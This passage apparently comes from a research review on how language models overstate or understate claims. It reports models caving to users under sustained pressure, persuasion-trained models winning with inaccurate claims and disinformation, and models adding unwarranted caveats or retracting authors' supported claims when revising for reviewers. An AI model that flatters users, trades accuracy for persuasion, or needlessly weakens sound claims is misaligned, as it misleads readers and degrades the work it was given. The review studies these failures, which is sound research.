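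Another sycophancy result had grown stronger, and models' praise still follows the user's preference. This result is the closest of these to claim inflation, because praise is a claim about how good something is, and a user's liking for an essay isn't evidence that the essay is good. A model that has learned to defend Canberra as Australia's capital against a user who insists on Sydney may therefore still call a weak argument convincing because the user seems fond of it. One possible reason for the difference is that developers can check a factual answer automatically and reward the model for holding firm, but people rarely agree on how good an essay is.

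Even the result on challenges may have weakened less than the retest suggests. Earlier tests typically used short conversations with prepared objections. Huang (2026), in *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, instead had a language model play a mistaken user who adapted its arguments for up to 25 turns. The test covered four commercial systems and three versions of a small open model, with 100 questions based on false assumptions and 100 unethical requests. Every model gave way more often as the conversation went on, and emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with this.

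The two studies are compatible, since a model can keep its answer after one objection and still abandon it after the twentieth. They also illustrate a wider problem with the word "sycophancy", which researchers use for caving under pressure, flattery, agreement and mirroring political views. Progress on one of these is weak evidence of progress on the others.

Huang also examined the written reasoning of models that made it available. When a model conceded, the correct position often still appeared in its reasoning, which is good evidence that lack of knowledge was not the main problem in those cases. It does not establish Huang's further suggestion that the model "chooses to please a user", because a trained habit of conceding could produce the same reasoning. The hospital records showed a similar gap between recognising a hedge and keeping it.

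### Separating the user's hope from the model's habit

To find out how much sycophancy adds to claim inflation, an experiment would have to vary the user's view and measure how strong the model's claims are. The studies by Calacci, Huang, and Queen and Zou don't do this, because they measure agreement, concession and praise rather than claim strength. A suitable test could give a model the same set of studies with mixed results and three versions of a request, in which the user hopes a treatment works, doubts that it works, or expresses no view.

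Suppose the model overstates the treatment's benefits in 30 of 100 summaries for the neutral user, 45 for the hopeful one and 20 for the doubtful one. The model would then be overstating benefits even when the user expresses no view, and the user's hope would account for the 15 extra cases. The doubtful user's summaries might still be no more accurate than the neutral user's, because the model could be understating the benefits in some of them. The judge would therefore have to score both overstatement and understatement, without seeing which user made each request.

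Running the test before and after preference training would show which of these tendencies the training changed. If all three rates rose by the same amount, the training would have led the model to make stronger claims in general. If only the rate for the hopeful user rose, sycophancy would be the better explanation, and a warning against flattery might help more than an instruction to keep hedges. The neutral request would need a fresh session with no stored profile, so that the model couldn't infer what the user hoped to hear.

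## What training for persuasion does to accuracy

Ordinary preference training rewards answers that people like, which can lead models to make stronger claims as a side effect. Developers can also reward a model directly for changing people's minds. The model can then earn the reward with false claims, as long as they persuade people.

### Rewarding a change of mind

To measure persuasion, researchers typically ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with a model. Opinions can shift for other reasons, so a control group has no persuasive conversation, and

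persuasive effect = average agreement after persuasion − average agreement in the control group

If the averages are 58 and 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people may have moved a lot.

The simplest way to make a model more persuasive is to give it a better prompt. Developers can also train it to imitate conversations that changed people's opinions. In a third method, the model drafts a dozen replies and sends the one that a reward model predicts will change the person's opinion most.

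In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested all three methods in experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Nineteen models, from a tiny Qwen model to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

The researchers compared eight prompts. The basic prompt just told the model to be as persuasive as possible, while others asked for stories, appeals to the person's moral values, or plenty of high-quality facts and evidence. The prompt for facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the basic prompt. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic prompt.

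### What happened to the facts

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. 81% of the claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

The most persuasive models were less accurate when prompted to give facts. With this prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

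Training for persuasion had mixed effects on accuracy. The table shows the changes in percentage points. The first two rows are for a small and a large Llama model.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model picks the replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| The model imitates persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 replaces the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |

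The reward model raised the small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It helped commercial models much less, adding 0.6 points on average.

The newer GPT-4o showed the largest loss of accuracy, but this is weak evidence about training for persuasion, because OpenAI had changed the model in ways outsiders could not see and may not have been aiming for persuasion at all. The reward model is a cleaner test, and it lowered accuracy by only about two claims in a hundred.

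Combining the most persuasive settings reduced accuracy further. In the 500 conversations that the researchers' analysis predicted would be most persuasive, the models made an average of 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions. A person in one of these conversations therefore saw roughly six or seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and about fifteen accurate claims instead of five.

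### Why a long run of claims persuades

Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against members of the public, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters. The models were more persuasive than all three groups.

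The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models went from making about 37 claims per conversation to 12, and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

That experiment changed the length and speed of messages along with the number of claims, so it can't show that the claims alone made the difference. But the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words was. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular person. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. It isn't possible to tell from the data which of these explanations is right.

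Accuracy seems to matter little to how persuasive an argument is. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People also seemed largely unable to spot the errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up".

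### Competing for customers, voters and attention

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, the reward model learned from real changes of opinion. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained models to win over a simulated audience. Two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o mini played 20 audience members, each of whom compared two messages and chose one. The researchers then trained each model on the winning messages. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought of each message.

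GPT-4o compared the finished messages with their sources and flagged misrepresentation or disinformation. The table shows the results of training with text feedback. Each trained model competed against its earlier version, so a win rate of 50% means a tie.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Flagged before training | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
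| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Flagged messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Real people also chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the simulated audience was a fair guide to human preferences on that task.

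The paper's abstract makes the pattern look stronger than it is. It reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. In the sales results, the increases with text feedback are even smaller, amounting to three or four pitches per model if each model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products.

The abstract also combines figures from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain came from the simpler training and the rise came from training with text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Disinformation in campaign statements still rose by 22 to 27% for both models under both kinds of training, so the finding about elections doesn't depend on the mismatch.

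Llama's social media posts don't fit the claim that competition "consistently erodes alignment". The trained versions of the model won more often and produced less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches are another difficult case, because misrepresentation rose while the win rate barely changed.

### Persuasion without the errors

The errors look more like a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one large Llama model to use made-up information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 percentage points higher than with the ordinary prompt for facts, but it was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion after the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

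Persuasiveness and accuracy can also rise together. Among models with the same conversational training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

One plausible explanation for the loss of accuracy is that a model asked for many facts soon runs out of well-established ones and starts using doubtful ones. The reward doesn't discourage this, because a doubtful claim persuades about as well as a sound one.

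A developer could change that by subtracting a penalty for errors:

reward = predicted change in opinion − λ × number of inaccurate claims

Suppose one reply makes six claims, two of them false, and another makes five accurate claims. At 0.3 points of persuasion per claim, the predicted effects are 1.8 and 1.5 points, so a reward model that scores only persuasion ranks the reply with the errors higher. Subtracting a penalty of λ for each false claim reverses the ranking if λ is above 0.15, though the accurate reply is predicted to be 0.3 points less persuasive.

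Neither the 2025 experiments nor *Moloch's Bargain* penalized inaccuracy, so they show what happens when accuracy goes unrewarded, but not how much less persuasive a careful model would be. In the nearest evidence, Wen and colleagues found that models trained with a reward for correctness misled people far less often. However, those models answered questions and had no assigned side to defend.

### False claims and overstated ones

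A penalty for inaccurate claims would work only as well as the fact-checker. Checking claims one at a time can miss an overstatement, as it did with the spelling summary. A model arguing that a health service should pay for the treatment in the first example could cite the 12% lower rate of illness, leave out that the difference was three people, and still get a perfect score for accuracy.

Both Hackenburg studies checked claims this way, which matters because the models had instructions to argue for one side. The 2025 study rated accuracy by degree, so an overstated claim might have scored 60 and a careful version 90, but both would count as accurate in the percentages above. The researchers found the same pattern in the average ratings, so part of the decline could be overstatement, but they didn't separate it from plain falsehood.

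*Moloch's Bargain* compares messages with a source, which is closer to the definition of claim inflation, but its categories also cover both inflated and invented claims. One product description for a watch case didn't mention the material. After the simpler training, the model wrote that the case was "made from high-quality materials", which El and Zou describe as "not strictly false". After text feedback, it invented the claim that the case was silicone. In a post about a bombing, the trained model changed "at least 78" deaths to 80, a small error that also removed the indication that the figure was a minimum.

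These studies support the conclusion that training for persuasion can make a model less accurate. A model that becomes less accurate in this way will probably also state claims more strongly than the evidence warrants, but the studies did not count how many hedges the models dropped or how many findings they broadened.

### Confident words and belief

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that their models were more persuasive than people because they sounded more certain. The models used fewer maximisers (words that push a claim to its extreme), boosters and hedges than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for all three didn't reduce the models' advantage. Earlier research had partly attributed a language model's advantage over people to maximisers.

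So the models made many statements, most of them plain. This pattern fits the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which people relied on plain answers about as often as on answers that expressed certainty. The pattern doesn't show that hedges don't make claims less persuasive, because hedges were not randomly added or removed. A direct test would have a model make the same claims to some people with "may" and to others without it.

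The resulting beliefs fade but don't always disappear. When the researchers contacted participants five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Memory of a road sign

Overstated text might also change what people remember. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people a short animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign. One or two days later, the participants read a summary of the video and took a memory test. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that, in the final sample of 328 people, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary chose the sign they had seen, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong sign.

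The effect is large, but it has several possible explanations. Some people may have misremembered the sign because of the summary. Others may never have noticed the sign and taken the answer from the text, which would mislead them without altering any memory. The 39-point gap also includes any help people got from the accurate summary. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) goes further than this evidence when it says the summaries can "rewrite human episodic memory".

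SmarterArticles calls 44.8% "worse than a coin toss". If about half of the participants read the misleading version, the margin of error runs from roughly 37% to 52%, so their answers were about as good as guesses. The timing may have added to the effect. In experiments from 1978, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues found that misleading information reduced accuracy more when people received it just before a memory test than right after the event. Participants in this study read the summary in the same session as the test.

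According to Khusainov's Russian news report on the experiment (2026), the effect held whether readers believed a person or an AI had written the summary.

### From a false detail to a stronger one

The researchers themselves put the wrong sign into the summaries, so the experiment shows how a false detail affects memory, not how often models add one. They tested that separately by asking ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 20 summaries of the videos. All 20 contained errors, and 19 left out the collision, but the memory experiment didn't test the effect of omissions.

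Changing a stop sign to a yield sign is also a poor stand-in for dropping the word "may". Someone who clearly remembers a stop sign can reject a summary that mentions a yield sign, but someone who remembers that a treatment "may help" could read "helps" without noticing a conflict. Readers might therefore accept the overstatement more easily, or it might change their beliefs less because the two versions are so close. Most people who read a summary of a paper have also never seen the paper, so they have no memory of it to distort and form their first belief from the stronger version.

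A 1974 experiment by Loftus and John Palmer comes closer to inflation. They showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going, changing only the strength of the verb in the question. People gave higher speeds when asked about cars that "smashed" into each other than when the verb was milder, such as "hit". A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were more likely to remember broken glass, although the films showed none. However, the words came from a question and concerned something people had watched.

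Evidence on written sources is less clear. In Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' *Slip Through the Chat*, 180 people read an article and then were given one of five follow-ups, including an honest summary, a misleading summary and a conversation with a misleading chatbot. The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* reports that the misleading summary produced slightly more false memories than an honest summary or no summary, but the difference could have been due to chance. With about 36 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

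Summaries of product reviews are a more direct example of a model making text stronger by leaving something out. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* describes a study with 70 participants at the University of California San Diego. In the article's example, a reviewer likes a headlamp but complains about its stiff headband and awkward charging port, and the summary keeps only the praise. People who read such summaries made different decisions from people who read the original reviews.

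Readers may not realise how much a summary has affected them. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) randomly varied the Amazon reviews and AI summaries that 278 people saw. Both changed people's opinions of the products, and negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. Participants said they preferred the customer reviews, but often underestimated how much the AI summaries had influenced them.

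## Whether reviewer models catch overstated claims

A reviewer model is a language model told to find faults in a text so that the writer can correct them. Usually, one model writes a draft, another criticizes it, and the first revises it. A single model can also do both jobs. The reviewer may receive the sources along with the draft, or only the draft.

A reviewer who has the original report of the spelling study can notice that the summary leaves out an important result, that the app's benefit had gone after three months, and tell the writer to put it back. A reviewer with only the summary can't know this. That reviewer might object instead that two schools are too few, and the writer might add a caveat about sample size. The summary would then sound more careful but still leave out the main limitation.

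A reviewer has to find the inflated claims, leave the sound ones alone, and lead to a revision that is better than the draft. It can do one of these well and another badly. For example, a reviewer that objects to everything will find every inflated claim but will also object to every sound one. *FactReview* (2026), which tests claim-checking reviewers, therefore measures both how often a system accepts a flawed claim and how many sound claims it confirms.

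### How far to trust a flag

Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of inflated claims and, by mistake, 15% of sound ones. If p is the share of claims that are inflated, then

share of flags that are right = 0.80p / (0.80p + 0.15(1 − p))

In a draft with 100 claims, 30 of them inflated, the reviewer correctly flags 24 and wrongly flags 10 or 11, so about 70% of its flags are right. In a more careful draft of the same length with only 10 inflated claims, a reviewer just as skilled correctly flags 8 and wrongly flags 13 or 14, so about 37% are right. A writer who softened every flagged claim in the careful draft would damage more claims than they repaired.

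Repeated review lowers the share of flags that are correct. If the writer fixes the 24 inflated claims the reviewer caught in the first round, 6 remain. Even if the reviewer again had an 80% chance of catching each of those, only about a quarter of its flags in the second round would be correct.

These rates are invented, but real ones can be similar. Singha Roy and colleagues used a judge that had evidence from an agent that searched for opposing findings, but an annotator upheld 62% of the judge's flags.

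### Errors planted in papers

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors reviewer systems miss by planting 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They tested twelve systems, including their own, Skepthical, which fetches cited papers and checks calculations with software. A panel of three models decided whether each review had found each error. A human annotator also checked only one paper, and agreed with 127 of the panel's 132 verdicts on it.

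Some of these errors inflate claims. In one paper, the researchers extended a conclusion about a single kind of black-hole system to "all classes of compact binary inspirals". In another, they deleted "for several leptonic channels" from a sentence about dark matter searches, so that a cited result about some kinds of particle seemed to apply to all. The table shows average detection rates for the categories that include such changes, excluding two small open models that found almost nothing.

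| Planted error | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeping generalisation, or a contradiction within the paper | 69.3% | 80.7% |
| Cited finding loses a condition, or its type of method is wrong | 13.1% | 31.1% |
| Cited finding loses a detail of method, or its number shifts slightly | 8.7% | 21.5% |

Each category also includes errors other than inflation, and Zubeldia and colleagues give no separate rates. Still, the gap is large and easy to explain. A reviewer can catch a sweeping generalisation by reading carefully, because it conflicts with the rest of the paper, but has to open the cited paper to see that a cited finding has lost its condition. Models often drop such conditions when they summarise research, so reviewers without the sources are likely to miss many of the overstatements described earlier.

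Detection rates also vary widely by model. Given a one-sentence request for a referee's report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of all planted errors in astrophysics, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Claude's rate to 53.3% and Gemini's to 37.3% but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. A much shorter prompt that only named the kinds of error to look for gave Claude most of the same gain but produced more false alarms. On the clean astrophysics papers, 17 to 27% of the flags under the short prompt were clearly false, compared with 3 to 6% under the detailed one.

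For most systems and prompts in the main comparison, fewer than 10% of the flags on clean papers were clearly false. The formula above uses a different rate, the share of sound claims that reviewers wrongly flag. The 10% figure also leaves out flags the judges found ambiguous, and the judges agreed much less about false alarms than about planted errors.

### False alarms on published research

People with the right expertise can judge false alarms better. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and three models, which could also read the supplementary files and code.

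| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct |
|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% |
| Weakest human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% |

About one in six of the models' criticisms was wrong or unclear. When the models were right, the scientists rated their points as more significant than those of the best human reviewer. But each model could raise at most five points per paper. A reviewer that must check every sentence for overstatement can't stop at its five best points, so it may be wrong more often.

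Three weaknesses accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms: limited knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of long papers, and treating minor issues as serious ones. The last is itself a form of overstatement, and it can lead a writer who trusts the criticism to add an exaggerated caveat.

Reviewer models also repeat some complaints from paper to paper. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) sorted the weaknesses that models list into 14 themes, one of which was limited experiments and too little evidence for broad claims. That complaint is often fair, but a writer learns less from it if the reviewer makes it about most papers.

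Another model could check each criticism before the writer acts on it, but current models don't seem reliable enough. *Peerify* (2026) asked models whether reviewers' statements about a paper were true according to the paper. The best scored 0.45 to 0.50 on a measure that balances missed and mistaken labels, where 1 is perfect.

Other tests of whole reviews have had mixed results. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), models failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not received. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o referee papers from two finance conferences. Papers it scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in a top journal within two years. Its judgements of correctness and exposition were informative, but its judgements of originality and significance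 were not. This is mildly encouraging, because spotting an overstatement is more like judging correctness than judging originality or significance. However, a score that helps to predict publication doesn't show that the model can find an overstated sentence.

### Defensive writing

Early work on automated review, from the ReviewRobot system in 2020 to comparisons of GPT-4's comments with human reviews in 2024, was mostly about the quality of the comments. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to an author's claims when a model revises a text with a reviewer in mind.

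They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. They gave each paragraph to twelve models, with a note about where it appeared in the paper, and asked them to revise it so that it "holds up under peer review". Eight of the models were versions of GPT, from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra.

Liao and colleagues call a change defensive if it narrows or questions a claim without support in the material the writer had. They measured this in two ways. In the first, another model labelled every sentence and counted ungrounded qualifications, which are added caveats or doubts that nothing in the material supports. These included statements about what the results "do not establish", limitations that the source never mentions, and vague phrases such as "in the evaluated settings". The rate is

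ungrounded qualifications per 100 words = 100 × sentences with one / total words

In a test with planted sentences, the model correctly labelled 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and mislabelled 6% of the ordinary claims and genuine limitations.

The second measure, claim tracking, checks how each of the authors' 482 claims appears in the rewrite. A claim counts as softened if the rewrite makes it more tentative or limits it to the tested settings, and as retracted if the rewrite states that the authors have not shown it. The table gives the results for most of the models.

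| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
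| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

Softening grew gradually across the GPT series, but only GPT-6 Astra often retracted claims. It did so in about 40% of the paragraphs that analysed results. Two other models repeated the claim tracking on a sample and also found the most retractions in GPT-6 Astra's rewrites. They often disagreed about which claims it had retracted, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figure of 7.9%.

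GPT-6 Astra also wrote defensively when it had no author's text to revise. In a separate task, the models wrote paragraphs from a fact sheet listing a paper's method and all its results, including the unfavourable ones. The prompt didn't mention review, but every discussion paragraph from GPT-6 Astra had at least one ungrounded qualification.

### Requests that trigger it

The researchers then varied the request. The table shows what GPT-6 Astra did to the authors' claims.

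| Request | Softened | Retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |
| Maximise the chances of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |

Asking the model for accuracy led to about as many retractions as asking it to make the paper survive peer review, which suggests that the prospect of review wasn't the only cause. Asking for acceptance led to far fewer, although the stakes for the author are the same. Any instruction to check the claims seems to trigger retractions, and an instruction to anticipate criticism has the strongest effect.

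None of the twelve models added unsupported qualifications when asked only to polish. But in the *Paper Pilot* test described earlier, a request for "more polished and compelling" text led models to go beyond the evidence. A few words about style or accuracy in a user's request can therefore push a text towards overstatement or needless doubt.

Receiving criticism had a larger effect than expecting it. In another experiment, four models each wrote a critical review of a paragraph, revised the paragraph to address it, and repeated this twice. After one round, GPT-5.5 had retracted 10.8% of the authors' claims, GPT Sol 5.6 had retracted 18.3%, and GPT-6 Astra had retracted 25.3%, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one case, the authors had written that their network "has better stability properties", and a model revised this to say "we therefore do not claim" that it does.

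More rounds of review didn't restore the claims. GPT-6 Astra's retraction rate fell to 17.4% by the third round, but by then 24 to 30% of the original claims had disappeared from the four models' texts. From a small sample, the researchers judged that only about a third of these disappearances were defensive. The paragraphs had also grown to two or three times their original length. The models couldn't run new experiments or add results, so they could do little in response to requests for more evidence except add words or give up the claim.

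### Whether the caution was right

A retraction may be a good correction, but the models had only part of each paper, so two PhD students compared GPT-6 Astra's rewrites with the full papers. They used the rewrites produced when the request mentioned a reviewer's likely concerns. They judged 58 claims, 46 of which claim tracking had marked as retracted.

Both students found that the rewrite had changed 48 of the claims. They agreed that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary, and they disagreed or were less sure about the rest. All 20 changes to claims that both considered overstated or contradicted were warranted, and all 4 changes to claims that both considered supported were unnecessary. The remaining cases were mostly explanations of results, which the evidence often neither confirmed nor ruled out.

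One warranted retraction concerned a method for showing which words a language model relies on. The authors had written that the method did better on some datasets because those datasets were simpler. GPT-6 Astra wrote that the comparisons did not establish this, which was correct because the paper had never separated the length of the texts from their other features. An unnecessary change concerned lay summaries from the journal *eLife*. The model wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification", but the paper's readability scores confirmed that these summaries simplify more than others.

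The model made these changes without seeing the evidence that settled them. It may have learned that authors' explanations often go further than their data, a rule that works on average but can't identify the exceptions. The check mainly covers claims the model had criticized, so it doesn't show how many overstated claims the model missed. The students both called only 18 of the changes retractions, which suggests the automatic count of 46 was too high.

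The added caveats were worse. Of 60 ungrounded qualifications from three models, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. A redundant caveat added nothing new for a careful reader, often because the authors had already limited the claim. So GPT-6 Astra was fairly good at choosing which claims to back away from, but many of the caveats it added in doing so were unnecessary.

In a more direct test, a small DeepSeek model did poorly at finding overstatements. The researchers had it label the authors' claims using the sheets of facts, and two other students labelled 40 of the claims from the same material. Both students agreed with 9 of the model's 12 "supported" labels, but they never both agreed with any of its 12 "overstated" or "contradicted" labels. The sample is small, and GPT models had retracted most of the claims, but the result is a reason to check such flags before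 trusting them.

### AI reviewers and human readers

Liao and colleagues also asked two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to review the rewrites. Both gave higher scores to text revised to address a reviewer's concerns than to text the same writer had only polished. When GPT-6 Astra was the writer, the average overall score rose by 1.22 points out of 10, and the soundness score by 1.84.

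Part of this is reasonable, because the reviewers saw only one paragraph, and a narrower claim fits the evidence in one paragraph better. To isolate the effect of ungrounded caveats, the researchers had another model delete only those caveats from 144 rewrites. The average overall score fell by 0.82 and soundness by 1.12. The deletions also shortened the texts, and scores fell most where the cuts were largest, so lost content may explain some of the drop. But even where the cuts removed less than 15% of the words, the overall score fell by 0.41.

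Human readers reacted differently. Four PhD students each read 20 of GPT-6 Astra's paragraphs, half polished and half revised to address a reviewer's concerns.

| Average rating | Polished | Revised for a reviewer's concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (1–7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Effort needed (1–7) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| How certain the authors seem (1–5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |

The students answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the extra caveats made them work harder but did not stop them from finding the facts. Four readers are too few to generalize from, but the contrast is notable because the AI reviewers had rated the revised versions as clearer.

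These AI reviewers reward the hedges that the reward model tested by Zhou and colleagues penalised, but neither preference depends on whether the evidence calls for a hedge. A writing model trained on such review scores could learn to add caveats to every claim, including well-supported ones. Liao and colleagues advise against using AI review scores to select revisions or train models to revise unless someone also checks the qualifications against the evidence.

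### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first reviewer's. If a second reviewer with the same rates of 80% and 15% also checks the earlier draft with 30 inflated claims, the writer can act on a flag from either reviewer, or only on claims that both flag.

| Reviewers | Inflated claims found | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
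| One reviewer | 24 | 10.5 | 70% |
| Two with independent errors, either flags | 28.8 | 19.4 | 60% |
| Two with independent errors, both flag | 19.2 | 1.6 | 92% |
| Two with identical errors, either or both flag | 24 | 10.5 | 70% |

A second reviewer whose errors are independent of the first's can cut the number of missed claims from 6 to about 1 if a flag from either reviewer counts, or remove most of the false flags if both must flag a claim, but it can't do both. If the two make identical errors, the second adds nothing, and their agreement makes their mistakes look better founded than they are.

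Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. If each reviewer misses a share m of the inflated claims, and r is the correlation between their results, then

share missed by both = m² + r × m(1 − m)

Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations from 0.2 to 0.54 between pairs of reviewers or groups of reviewers on the astrophysics papers. The correlation between Skepthical and Claude Code, a coding agent with similar instructions, was 0.27. If their misses had that correlation and each missed 20% of inflated claims, both would miss 2.5 of the 30 on average, compared with 1.2 if their misses were independent. A correlation of 0.54 would raise the average to 3.8.

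The study by Kim and colleagues suggests that models often miss the same things. One AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the points that human reviewers had raised. The three models together raised 46.3%, but they would have raised about 61% if their misses had been independent. Pairs of criticisms from different models also matched 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs from different people. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the human reviews were about twice as long, and longer lists contain more pairs that could not match.

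The overlap may also be growing among human reviewers, many of whom now use language models. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same paper have become less independent in content and wording. Overlap rose even between reviews that a detector did not flag as AI-written, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from language models.

### Sources and model families

Access to the sources helps most clearly when the reviewer model lacks prior knowledge of the literature. Skepthical, which read the cited papers, found 46.7% of the planted citation errors in the astrophysics papers, while no other system in the main comparison found more than 26.7%. In the machine-learning papers it found 53.3%, but several systems that had not opened the cited papers did as well or slightly better. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute this to the models' better knowledge of machine learning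 and to the errors in those papers being easier to recognise from general knowledge.

Giving a reviewer model access to the cited papers doesn't ensure that it reads them. In the astrophysics test, Claude Code could have downloaded the papers but never did, whereas Skepthical's procedure requires it to retrieve them. Even Skepthical missed more than half of the citation errors in that test, mostly because it never selected the sentences containing them for checking. A reviewer that checks every claim in a draft would avoid that failure but would cost more to run.

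A model may also write an overstatement that it would recognise in a separate check. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models about research questions that nobody had yet answered. The models made these questions sound partly studied and overstated what related papers had established, but they recognised most of the overstatements when separately asked to check the papers' full texts. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of 40 such questions to be unstudied, but it stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers.

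Zyskind raised that figure to 95% with the same model by building an answer in a fixed form from the model's own judgement and its separate checks of the papers. This procedure kept the results of the checks from getting lost in the prose. A fixed form suits a question with a short answer, such as whether anyone has studied something. It would be harder to use for a long report, where the writer still has to turn each correction into a sentence.

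The case for a reviewer from a different model family is weaker. Such a reviewer avoids the preference that some judges show for related models' work, and it may bring different knowledge. But the three reviewers that Kim and colleagues tested came from different developers, and their reviews still overlapped a good deal. The two AI reviewers in the defensive-writing study also came from different developers, and both rewarded unsupported caveats. Skepthical, which combines models from three companies, found 70.6% of the astrophysics errors, only slightly more than the 68.9% that GPT-5.5 found alone with the short list of errors to look for.

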